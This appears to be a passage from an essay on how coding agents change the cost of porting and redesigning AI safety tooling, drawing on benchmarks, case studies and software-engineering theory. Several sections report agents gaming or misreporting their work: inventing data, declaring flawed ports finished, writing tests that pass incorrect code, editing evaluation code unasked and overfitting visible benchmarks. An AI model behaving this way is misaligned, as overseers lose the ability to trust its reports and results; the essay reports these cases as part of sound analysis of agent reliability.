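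The internal figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve models. The lower figure may be more relevant to interpretability libraries, which have to work closely with the code that runs a model. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the rise.

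A rough calculation turns these success rates into values of $s$. Suppose that briefing an agent and checking its work takes a fraction $c$ of the time the task would take by hand, that the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and that the developer does the task by hand if it fails. On average, the task then takes $c + (1-p)$ of the old time, so

$$s = \frac{1}{c + 1 - p}$$

If $c$ is a tenth, $s$ is about 3.2 at a success rate of 79%, 1.6 at 46%, and 1.2 at 25%. For $s$ to reach 10, the agent would have to succeed every time.

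This is probably too pessimistic about the failures. A failed attempt often leaves usable code, and a developer can correct an agent partway through. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. But a tenth may be too little time for checking, especially for a harness whose errors don't cause crashes. A tenfold fall is plausible for work that an agent can test as it goes, as in many ports. For coding in general, the published success rates suggest a smaller fall.

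### How much of a rebuild is coding

No maintainer of a major safety tool seems to have published a breakdown of working time, so evidence about $f$ has to come from elsewhere. Amdahl's law gives a lower bound on $f$ from a project's overall speedup. If the whole project becomes $S$ times faster, $f$ must be at least $1 - 1/S$, even if the automated part now takes no time.

One interpretability researcher's estimates in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* show how much $f$ can change within a single project. The researcher's team was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into simpler components. They were testing many small variations on toy models, with short runs and fairly concrete measures of success. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of tooling improvements, with no improvement in the models, could make this work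 three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier.

Two months later, the researcher revised the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, runs now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret, so more of the work was deciding which variations were worth running. The original estimate implies that agents could take over at least 67% to 80% of the work, and the revised one only 33% to 50%. The researcher still thought the original estimate was right for the earlier kind of work. These are one person's guesses, but safety tools often go through a similar change, starting as prototypes on small models and later having to work on large ones.

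Researchers at OpenAI gave a less direct estimate in a survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the work is about 1.7 times faster and $f$ is at least 40%. With $s$ at 10, $f$ would be about 44%, close to its value for the redesign in the example. But the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them, so an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence.

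The best evidence for a larger share is *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If AI assistance explained all of it, AI would have taken over at least 47% of the work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a speedup of about two already rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, although a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

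That is reasonable evidence that automating coding has more than a small effect. It is weaker evidence about how much labour a safety tool takes to build, because the rate at which benchmark scores improve doesn't measure labour. METR also had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Coding can be a small share of a project's work, as it was for seL4. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general methods and tools and 11 into work specific to seL4. Eliminating the design and coding work would therefore have reduced the total effort by about 10%, or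 17% if the general methods and tools are not counted.

A team repeating the project today could save much more, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof, and agents are good at work they can check. The Rundown AI notes that when OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, many came with formal versions of the proofs. Agents could take on a large part of the 20 person-years as well. But a proof checker can't verify that the specification describes the kernel people need. In the formula, then, $f$ should include any work whose results a computer can check, even if it isn't coding in the usual sense.

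Much of the work of redesigning a safety tool has no such check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is the sort of work a new harness requires, and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. For now, that part of a redesign belongs in $1-f$.

### What the falling price of AI leaves out

One widely cited trend seems to imply a much larger $s$. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

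Using this figure as the rate at which coding gets cheaper would be a mistake. A 13-fold annual fall corresponds to an $r$ of about 2.6. In the redesign example with 30 days lost per year, the waiting formula would give a delay of about six months, whereas with yearly halving it gave no delay.

The trend tracks the price of a model's output, but most of the cost of a rebuild is people's time. Suppose the coding part of a job now costs the equivalent of ten person-days, nine for people to brief agents and check their work and one for the agents' fees. A 13-fold fall in the fees would reduce the total from 10 days to about 9.1. This is Amdahl's law again, within coding. The five benchmarks behind the trend also cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none of them measures the cost of finishing a software project. A commenter on the article expects the cost of completed open-ended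 work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and a person's time to approve the result.

The trend also tracks a fixed level of performance, while developers tend to move on to better models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) constructed price indices from public data and found that quality-adjusted prices for AI services fell by about half each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 in October. Much of that increase may reflect more work getting done, but fees on that scale should be counted in the cost of coding.

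Lower prices help with coding in one way, by letting a team afford more attempts at the same task. How much this helps depends on how the team chooses between the attempts. A team porting a tool can run every version against the old program and keep one that matches. In a redesign, someone has to read the versions and work out which is right, so more attempts mean more reading.

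## Rewriting a tool when the old one still works

A coding agent porting a program has a working example of the right answer, which most programming tasks lack. Agents have rebuilt large programs by checking their code against that example, in some cases without human help.

### The loop

The agent starts with the old program, its documentation and a set of tests that pair inputs with the old program's outputs. It runs the old program on inputs of its own to learn how the program behaves, then writes a first version of the new one and runs the tests. It changes the code to fix any mismatches and reruns the tests until every output matches or the budget runs out.

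*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, measures how far an agent can get with this loop alone. It covers 25 existing programs, from Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography. The agent can run the original program but can't read its source code or go online, so it has to work out a structure for the whole program instead of translating it piece by piece. A scoring tool lets the agent check its code against the visible tests without ending the session.

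Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average, so that an agent can't pass by writing a table of the expected output for every input it has seen. For scoring, the benchmark copies the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new program can't call the old one. The printed output has to match exactly, and a rebuild counts as solved only if every test passes.

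Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* gives an example of what can happen without hidden tests. Luu left an agent in a loop for a month to build a regex engine, which is software that searches text for patterns. The agent had instructions not to overfit to the benchmark it could see, but no real supervision. Its engine was 1.4 times faster on that benchmark than what is probably the world's fastest general-purpose engine. On a different set of searches it was 10 times slower, and some searches ran so long that Luu gave up on them. Luu was testing speed, but an agent that can see every test can also overfit when the tests check for correct outputs.

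### Programs rebuilt from the outside

MirrorCode includes gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark doesn't count them as solved because they failed one edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

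If an engineer costs $100 an hour and works 40 hours a week, the human version would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, or roughly 30 to 270 times what the agent cost. This comparison is much better evidence for a large $s$ than the success rates from OpenAI's researchers, though it leaves out the time people spent collecting tests and setting up the environment.

The formula from the previous section, $s = 1/(c + 1 - p)$, helps explain the difference. On an ordinary task, somebody has to check the agent's work, which keeps $c$ high. In a port, the tests do most of the checking, so $c$ can be very small. The agent can also use the tests to correct its own mistakes, which raises $p$. If $c$ is 2% and the agent succeeds 95% of the time, $s$ is about 14.

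Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's overall results. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run was perfect, and for four more the best run passed over 99% of the tests. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. According to the same paper, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

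The average run did worse. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates at launch of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No model fully solved any of the largest programs, and one run on one of them took 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

A team porting a tool can run agents several times and keep whichever version matches the old program. Failed runs cost the team only the agents' fees, so its best run may matter more than the average.

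Epoch AI has used two configurations, and their scores are not comparable. For the paper, it ran all 25 programs, using six programming languages on the small and medium ones. Attempts had no time limit, but each was limited to 1 billion tokens, except on the large programs. For the leaderboard it now updates, Epoch AI leaves out the small programs and runs the other 15 in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. Each task gets three attempts of up to 10 billion tokens and seven days each. A model could therefore score lower on the leaderboard because the programs are harder, or higher because it can use more tokens. The launch scores are also weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models.

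The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped. This uncertainty matters most for a private evaluation harness that no model has seen. For an open-source library such as TransformerLens, a model that remembers the old code has an advantage, and the team would normally give it the code anyway.

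MirrorCode is harder than a normal port in that respect, because it withholds the source code. But it is easier than porting most safety tooling in another respect, because its programs print text and always give the same output for the same input. An interpretability library returns long lists of numbers that can differ slightly between machines, and an evaluation harness runs a model that may answer the same question differently each time.

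### Why ProgramBench scores were so much lower

Opus 4.7 did far worse on *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sounds almost identical. Agents had to rebuild a compiled program from the program itself and its usage documentation, without source code or internet access. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

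Size can't explain why the agents failed on all 200 programs. Some are enormous, including the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, but the median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree.

A more likely reason is that ProgramBench never shows the agent any tests. The agent can run the original as often as its budget allows, but it has to decide which inputs to try. The agent that wrote the tests had read the source code, so it knew about cases that an agent without the source might never think of. Yang and colleagues answer that the agent being tested could discover any expected behaviour by running the original, and their audit found no test that used an undocumented option. That makes the tests fair, but an agent can still miss behaviour it could have discovered.

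The agents also did much less work. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but Opus 4.7 made only 93 calls on average, so it must usually have stopped long before the step limit. GPT 5.4 made 16. Neither benchmark separates the effect of hiding the tests from the effect of spending less, and the two are probably connected, since an agent that sees no failing tests can easily conclude that it has finished.

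Some of what counts as failure or cheating on ProgramBench would be fine in a real port. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and flagged 20% to 36% of runs by the three stronger models as cheating, mostly for looking up the original source code, which a developer porting a library would want the agent to read.

ProgramBench also shows that the models tended to put everything in one file, with longer functions than human programmers write. A program like that can match the old one's outputs perfectly and still be unpleasant to maintain.

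### Eight rewrites of scientific software

Benchmarks leave out the users, the real data and most of the judgement that goes into replacing a working tool. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight case studies from people who used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in biology. The tools resemble safety tools in that small research teams build them, often for one paper, and other researchers then come to depend on them.

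| Project | What the software does | What the new version had to match | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Predicts targets for immune cells | Old predictions, within a small tolerance | Released; old weights still load |
| rustar-aligner | Finds where RNA fragments belong in a genome | The older program STAR's result for each fragment | Over 99.8% agreement on 10,000 fragments |
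| RustQC | Checks the quality of RNA data | The output of 15 older tools | Numerically equivalent, over 60 times faster |
| bayesm | Fits statistical models | Averages from the older package, within a tolerance | Within the tolerance, and faster |
| hifiasm | Assembles genomes | Quality thresholds set in advance | 14.7% less time on human data |
| HI.SIM | Simulates DNA data | Exactly the same output | 31% less time |
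| cyvcf2 | Reads files of genetic variants | Unchanged handling of those files | Modernised build and release process |
| HelixForge | Adds known mutations to real DNA data | The mutations requested | About 60 times faster, with smaller errors |

OpenAI has an interest in these results because it employs both lead authors and sells coding agents. The contributors reported on projects they had already finished, so the sample leaves out people who gave up, and Li and colleagues didn't reproduce every result. But several contributors used Anthropic's Claude Code, and they describe their agents' failures in detail.

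MHCflurry is the closest example to porting an interpretability library. It is a set of neural networks that predict which protein fragments are likely to be displayed to the immune system's T cells. Its developers started in 2015 with the software framework Theano and moved to TensorFlow in 2017. When TensorFlow changed how it ran models in 2019, they couldn't easily adapt their code, and from 2020 they relied on a compatibility mode. By then most open-source work was moving to PyTorch, a rival framework.

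In early 2025 one of the developers, Sergey Feldman, tried to move the software to PyTorch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He gave up after a week and 200 commits, having ported one component. A year later the team succeeded in about a month and a half. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns writing and reviewing the code, and changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. Feldman now thinks the port was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or an equivalent GPT model.

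The team made the comparison much easier by requiring the new version to load the old weights unchanged. If they had retrained the networks, any difference in predictions could have come from either the training or the port. With the same weights, both versions should give almost the same numbers. Almost is necessary because two frameworks can round differently, or add the same numbers in a different order. A common rule accepts a new value $y'$ in place of an old value $y$ if

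$$|y' - y| \le a + r|y|$$

where $a$ is a small absolute allowance and $r$ a small relative one. The MHCflurry team set limits of both kinds and checked every predicted quantity on 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune-system gene variants.

Most of the trouble came from networks that looked identical but weren't. For example, the two frameworks had different defaults for handling the edges of an input. The agents were good at replacing one framework's commands with the other's across dozens of files, but they left subtle errors throughout, and removing them took a great deal of human questioning. An interpretability library can have the same problem, because slightly wrong activations can look normal.

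STAR, a widely used program for finding where RNA fragments, called reads, came from in a genome, was a larger job, with over 20,000 lines of C and C++. Its active development seems to have stopped. The contributors rewrote it from scratch in Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. On 10,000 yeast reads, the new program agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones, after allowing for cases where STAR picks at random between equally good positions.

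That is impressive agreement, but people use STAR on far more data. RustQC's developers, for example, tested their program on a human dataset of about 186 million reads. If the Rust version of STAR disagreed with the original on 0.117% of those, as it did on the paired yeast reads, the two would give different results for more than 200,000 reads. The percentage doesn't show which reads those would be, so we can't tell from it whether the differences would matter.

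### The last stretch

Li and colleagues report that contributors often found the "last mile" took the most work. RustQC's developer had a first version within days but needed another month to make its output match the older tools' output. As in Amdahl's law, the agent sped up the coding so much that comparing outputs and tracking down differences became most of the job.

The STAR rewrite stalled at about 90% agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing any one made the test results worse, and the agent would then undo the fix. The contributors got past this by letting the agent add debugging output to both STAR and the new program, so that it could follow a single read through each and find the exact step where they diverged. They also told it to carry on even when a correct change temporarily lowered the score. One bug was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", which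 made no difference to most reads.

An agent in the simple loop can get stuck because it keeps only changes that raise the score. Someone may then have to give it a more detailed comparison than the final output. A team porting an interpretability library can do this fairly easily, because the library already records each layer's activations. If the new version's predictions are wrong, the team can start looking for the error at the first layer whose activations differ from the old version's.

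Real data also exposed errors that small or artificial tests had missed. When the contributors tried the STAR rewrite in a full analysis pipeline, they found that it doubled the reported average quality of the data and left out fields that a later program needed to estimate gene activity. RustQC's developer found many edge cases only at realistic scale. The agent's changes cut hifiasm's running time by 25.1% on synthetic data but only 14.7% on human data.

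Passing many tests may not be enough to show that a rewritten tool is reliable. If a program passes all $n$ tests in a random sample of the inputs it will receive, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about $3/n$ of those inputs. For 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench, that is 0.4%. But tests are rarely a random sample of real use, because developers choose inputs they have thought of, which are the ones the program is most likely to handle. For a safety tool, the best source of tests is probably the record of what researchers have already run on the old version.

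The agents' reports of success were unreliable. RustQC's agent nearly always identified the remaining differences but would describe them as "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" and declare the job finished. On svb, a data-compression library from the same contributor as the STAR rewrite, the agent wrote incorrect simplified methods and then tests that passed anyway. The contributor caught the errors by reading the code.

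The comparison itself can also be wrong. While the team was building HelixForge, a check raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agent responded by changing a correct program. An agent will work just as hard to match a faulty reference, so somebody has to check the comparison before trusting the agent to follow it.

### Airbnb's test files

Airbnb used a similar loop on test code instead of a finished program. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (2025), on the company's engineering blog, Charles Covey-Brandt describes moving nearly 3,500 test files from one web-testing library, Enzyme, to another, React Testing Library. The engineers couldn't just swap one set of commands for the other, because Enzyme lets a test look inside a component of a web page, while React Testing Library encourages tests of what a user would see.

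They had estimated the work would take a year and a half by hand, and they finished it in six weeks. Each file went through a series of automatic checks. When a file failed a check, the model received the error message and the current code and tried again. The first run completed 75% of the files in four hours. Four days of improving the prompts and rerunning the failures raised that to 97%. Engineers fixed the rest by hand in about another week, starting from the model's failed attempts. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, but the time was split much as it was in the scientific rewrites.

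Airbnb's check was weaker than MirrorCode's. Each new test had to run and pass, but a test that checks almost nothing will also pass. Airbnb reports that it preserved the tests' original intent and overall coverage (how much of the code the tests run), but a test can run a line of code without checking that its result is correct. A stricter comparison would deliberately add bugs to the components and see whether the new tests caught the same ones as the old tests. The same precaution makes sense for an evaluation harness, because a new scorer should fail the same bad answers as the old one and pass the same good ones.

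### METR's move to Inspect

METR has done this kind of port with its own evaluation harness. In 2023 it built Vivaria, a platform for running agents on tasks, and used it to estimate time horizons. METR (2026) announced in January that it had moved to Inspect. It doesn't credit coding agents with the work, so the move is evidence about how to check a port, but not about how quickly an agent can do one.

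METR changed its task set at the same time, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks. If it had published only the new results, readers could not have told whether a change in a model's time horizon came from the tasks or the platform, so it compared five models using the old tasks on both platforms.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria, in minutes | Horizon in Inspect, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
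| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Some of these changes look large, but the estimates are very uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the confidence interval in Inspect runs from under two hours to about 21. METR therefore also compared the two systems task by task, using a paired t-test. For each task, let $d_i$ be the model's success rate in Vivaria minus its success rate in Inspect. Over $n$ tasks, the test calculates

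$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sigma_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A value far from zero is unlikely to be chance. Comparing each task with itself removes the variation that comes from some tasks being much harder than others.

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, including Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon had risen by a third. METR suggests that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, and that Vivaria's suited them slightly better. It also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and found almost no difference. o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that the platform accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its published estimates.

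This is a good standard for porting a harness, but a match is much weaker evidence when the output is noisy. If the differences between tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average over 170 tasks would be about 2.3 percentage points, and METR could easily miss a shift of less than about 4.5 points. A researcher who compares an old model's score from one platform with a new model's score from another should allow for an error of at least that size.

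If a scorer only looks for a string or compares numbers, the old version can still serve as an exact reference for the new one. A team can run both on saved transcripts from old runs, and any difference in grades is a bug. The team then needs the statistical comparison only for the part of the harness that runs the model and for scorers that use a model as a judge.

The models needed to compare a new harness with the old one can also become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for which it had earlier results, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. For two models, it had to use results from earlier runs of the new tasks in Vivaria, because the developers had since withdrawn the models and it could no longer run them in Inspect. A team that expects to replace its harness should compare the two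 versions while it can still run the old models, even if the new harness isn't finished.

### What the agent can check for itself

In the scientific case studies, people had to do much less when the reference was more exact. HI.SIM had the strictest reference, since the new version had to match the old one's output byte for byte. Its agent wrote the benchmark and the checks, and nobody needed to intervene after the first prompt. The job was also small, which could explain why it went smoothly. But gotree was a large job, and an agent could still work on it alone for 14 hours because it could see exactly which outputs were still wrong.

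The contributor who rewrote STAR also used an agent to extend kuva, a library for drawing scientific charts that had no older program to match. The agent would report that a chart looked right when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong, so the contributor checked more than 900 charts by eye before a release. bayesm had a similar problem once its developers went beyond the old package. The copied parts matched the old package, but the new statistical methods at first gave plausible results that were wrong, and finding the faults took different kinds of checks.

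Every rewrite that needed little human time had a reference that the agent could consult repeatedly. In most cases the reference was an older program whose developers had already decided what the right output was. STAR's developers had made such decisions throughout more than 20,000 lines of code, and the agent could copy the results without knowing the reasons for them.

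## Knowing what to build

Whoever redesigns the tool needs those reasons to decide which of the old tool's choices still make sense, and that decision takes design knowledge. People have argued for about forty years that design knowledge is the scarce part of software, and two essays from the mid-1980s still contain much of the argument.

### Naur's theory and Brooks's essence

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain while writing the program. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory includes being able to explain what one does and answer questions about it. According to Naur, programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world matters it handles and why each part of the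 program is the way it is. They can also see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that source code and documentation could never fully convey this understanding.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full source code, written discussions of the design and personal advice from the group that wrote it. Even so, the original group found that several of their proposals didn't use facilities the compiler already had, and instead added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. Years later, after other programmers had taken over, Naur could still see the original structure, but unstructured additions had made it ineffective. This is only an anecdote, but the documentation was unusually good, so poor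 documentation doesn't explain what happened.

Naur's argument also partly supports treating tools as disposable. He considered a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the code still runs. Because reviving a dead program is so difficult, he thought a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh. But he expected the new team to build its own theory by doing the work. If a coding agent does the work instead, the team can end up with a new program that none of its members understands.

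Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made a related argument in "No Silver Bullet" (1986). He separated the essential difficulty of software, working out a complicated set of interlocking concepts, from the accidental difficulty of expressing them in code. He wrote that the hardest single part of building software is "deciding precisely what to build". Brooks predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Eliminating accidental work would achieve that only if it took up at least nine tenths of the effort, and he thought high-level languages had already removed much of it.

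Coding agents reduce some of the difficulty that Brooks called essential. Someone who asks for an evaluation harness doesn't have to decide how it should store its logs or retry a failed request, because the agent has learned reasonable answers from thousands of other programs. Brooks would have counted some of those decisions as essential. He also recommended building quick prototypes to find out what users want, and agents reduce the work of building them. But agents help mostly where other people have already solved the problem, and after a paradigm shift toolmakers have fewer existing solutions to draw on.

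### Three decisions in an interpretability library

The designer of an interpretability library has to choose which activations to expose. This can be hard for attention patterns, which can be very large. For a text of $n$ tokens, the pattern of each attention head (one of many parallel units in an attention layer) is a table with $n^2$ entries. With 256 tokens, as in SAELens' sample run, that is 65,536 entries per head. With 100,000 tokens, as in an agent's run, it is 10 billion, though half are zero because tokens can't draw on later ones. Fast attention code never stores the whole table, so a library that exposes it has to use a slower method. A coding agent can write either version, but the right choice depends on how often researchers will want the patterns and whether a few rows would be enough.

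The designer also has to know which simplifications are safe. By default, version 2 of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights to make its activations easier to interpret. One adjustment, called centering, subtracts the average from whatever each layer adds to the running list of activations. This is harmless in a model that uses LayerNorm, which rescales a list $x$ as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

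where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Adding the same number to every entry raises $\mu$ by that number and leaves $\sigma$ alone, so the result stays the same. Many newer models use RMSNorm instead:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Nothing here subtracts the mean, so centering would change the model's predictions.

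If a coding agent applied centering to an RMSNorm model, comparing the result's predictions with the original model's would reveal the mistake. In a LayerNorm model, centering leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the activations, so an autoencoder trained on centered activations may work badly on the original ones. Comparing predictions wouldn't reveal this subtler problem, so the designer has to know that two versions of a model can make the same predictions with different activations.

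A library's defaults can mislead too. To test whether a component matters, a researcher can replace its output with something else, such as zeros, its average output or its output on another sentence. Each of these options takes about a line of code and runs without errors. But many components never output anything close to zero, so zeros give the rest of the network an input unlike any in training. The prediction may then get much worse for that reason alone, so a library that uses zeros by default will make some components look more important than they are.

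### Agents and unfamiliar packages

In 2025 researchers at SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, found that coding agents lacked this kind of understanding. When the agents used PyTorch, they made small mistakes, such as passing an argument that one version of a function didn't accept. When they used specialist interpretability packages, they often misunderstood what the package did and how its parts fitted together. They kept having trouble with NNsight, even when they had working examples. NNsight lets a researcher write changes to a model's activations inside a special block of code, and the library makes those changes while the model runs. Someone who reads the block as ordinary code can easily get the order of events wrong.

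This looks a lot like Naur's compiler case, since the agents had the code and the examples but not the theory. The researchers had a simpler explanation, which was that models see far less code for safety packages than for PyTorch during training, and that benchmarks rarely test them on it. If that is the whole problem, better written guidance should fix much of it, whereas Naur would expect some of the problem to remain.

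Their main remedy was a package guide based on mistakes agents actually make. An agent reads the documentation, lists likely uses, tries them, and records its mistakes along with working code. A new agent then gets only the guide and a task. This step also tests how much of the theory someone has written down, because any mistake the new agent repeats points to something missing from the guide.

They also recommended fixed sandboxes, in which the experiment is already set up and the agent may change only certain files. For sparse autoencoders, a sandbox could include the training and evaluation scripts, and an agent could try a new design by editing one small part. The restriction matters because the researchers saw agents change evaluation code without being asked. An agent fixing an error about mismatched list sizes, for instance, could accidentally change how the evaluation scored the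 results. They thought a researcher might need about a day to build a good sandbox, which agents could then use for any number of variations. The researcher makes the design decisions in advance, while building the sandbox.

The same group gave an example to support scheduling advice like Paleka's. A researcher finishes ten small projects in six months and then one big project in two more, instead of spending seven months on the big one alone. This schedule only works if the plan for the big project is already detailed enough for agents to carry out.

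The researchers didn't report error rates, and they made their example guides with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Current agents probably use NNsight much better. But if a tool is redesigned after a paradigm shift, the models then available won't have been trained on the new version, so agents will again depend on its documentation.

### Thirteen solvers in two days

A medical imaging project gives a better idea of where people's time goes when an agent writes all the code. CT scanners send X-rays through the body from many angles, and software called a solver reconstructs an image from the measurements. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 implement, tune and compare 26 published solvers. The agent added 13 of them in two days and ran about 1,100 iterations in total. Maier and colleagues estimate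 that people spent a matter of hours on the solvers and benchmarking. The estimate is rough because it assumes 7.5 minutes of human time for each code change.

Most of the human effort went into the geometry pipeline, which converts measurements from a scanner spiraling around the patient into flat slices that the solvers can use. The agent also wrote this code, but people had to supervise many rounds of corrections before the result was physically correct.

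The scoring method suggests one reason for the difference. The agent tuned each solver to raise

$$hr = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{E}{E_0}\right)$$

where $E$ is the error in the solver's image and $E_0$ is the error of a standard simple reconstruction. The standard reconstruction depends on the geometry pipeline. If a fault in the pipeline doubled $E_0$, a solver no better than a correct standard reconstruction would score 0.5. So the agent could rely on the score for the solvers, but only after people who understood the physics had got the pipeline right.

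An interpretability library for a new architecture could divide in much the same way, with the code that extracts activations as the pipeline and the autoencoder variants as the solvers. An agent could try dozens of autoencoders in a weekend, but none would be useful if the library recorded the wrong activations.

People also supplied one of the study's main ideas, combining parts of existing solvers into a very small one. On breast images, the agent's first 20 attempts at this leveled off at a score of about 0.50. After a person began suggesting directions it hadn't tried, the agent reached 0.62. Maier and colleagues say the agent implemented, tuned and recombined known methods well but invented no new ones. They used a single agent with one fixed score, and report that other frontier models explored more widely in a related project.

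### Developer agents and experimenter agents

Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses agents both to write software and to do research, and finds that the two jobs have different requirements. Its *You and Your Research Agent* distinguishes developer agents, which produce lasting software, from experimenter agents, which produce a finished experiment with valid conclusions. Most agents are built for development, which has more training data, customers and benchmarks than research does.

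An experimenter agent usually has no equivalent of a developer agent's test suite, so it can't easily tell when an experiment is finished or whether the result is correct. Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic. One that couldn't download a dataset invented the data. Others called a poor result "meaningful signal" or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. Goodfire reduced the problem by having a second model review the work, and expects much of it to go away as models improve. The agents also had some successes. When Goodfire asked one for interesting features in a genomics model, it found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported.

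Goodfire thinks the current state of the code is often all the context a developer agent needs. In research, much of the context is in chat threads, memories of what failed and intuitions that collaborators have built up over weeks. Naur thought software also depends on knowledge that isn't in the code. Both can be right, because fixing a bug in a well-tested program takes much less of that knowledge than extending its design.

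Building a safety tool involves both development, such as adding a hook to TransformerLens, and experiments, such as testing whether an autoencoder's features are meaningful late in an agent's long run. The results of these experiments determine what the tool should do, and a redesign usually needs several of them before anyone can write a final specification.

Goodfire also warns that developer agents can produce software too complex for people to understand, so the team has to keep using agents to maintain it. By Naur's standard such a program is dead, though a good enough agent might keep it working for years. That may be acceptable for a website, but it is riskier for a tool meant to show whether AI systems can be trusted, because the people relying on it couldn't explain why anyone should believe its results.

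### Agents that come up with the ideas

The best reply to Naur and Brooks is that agents will soon do the design as well. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 are the main evidence for this in AI safety. Both used what the company calls automated alignment researchers, agents that propose their own ideas, run experiments and share their findings.

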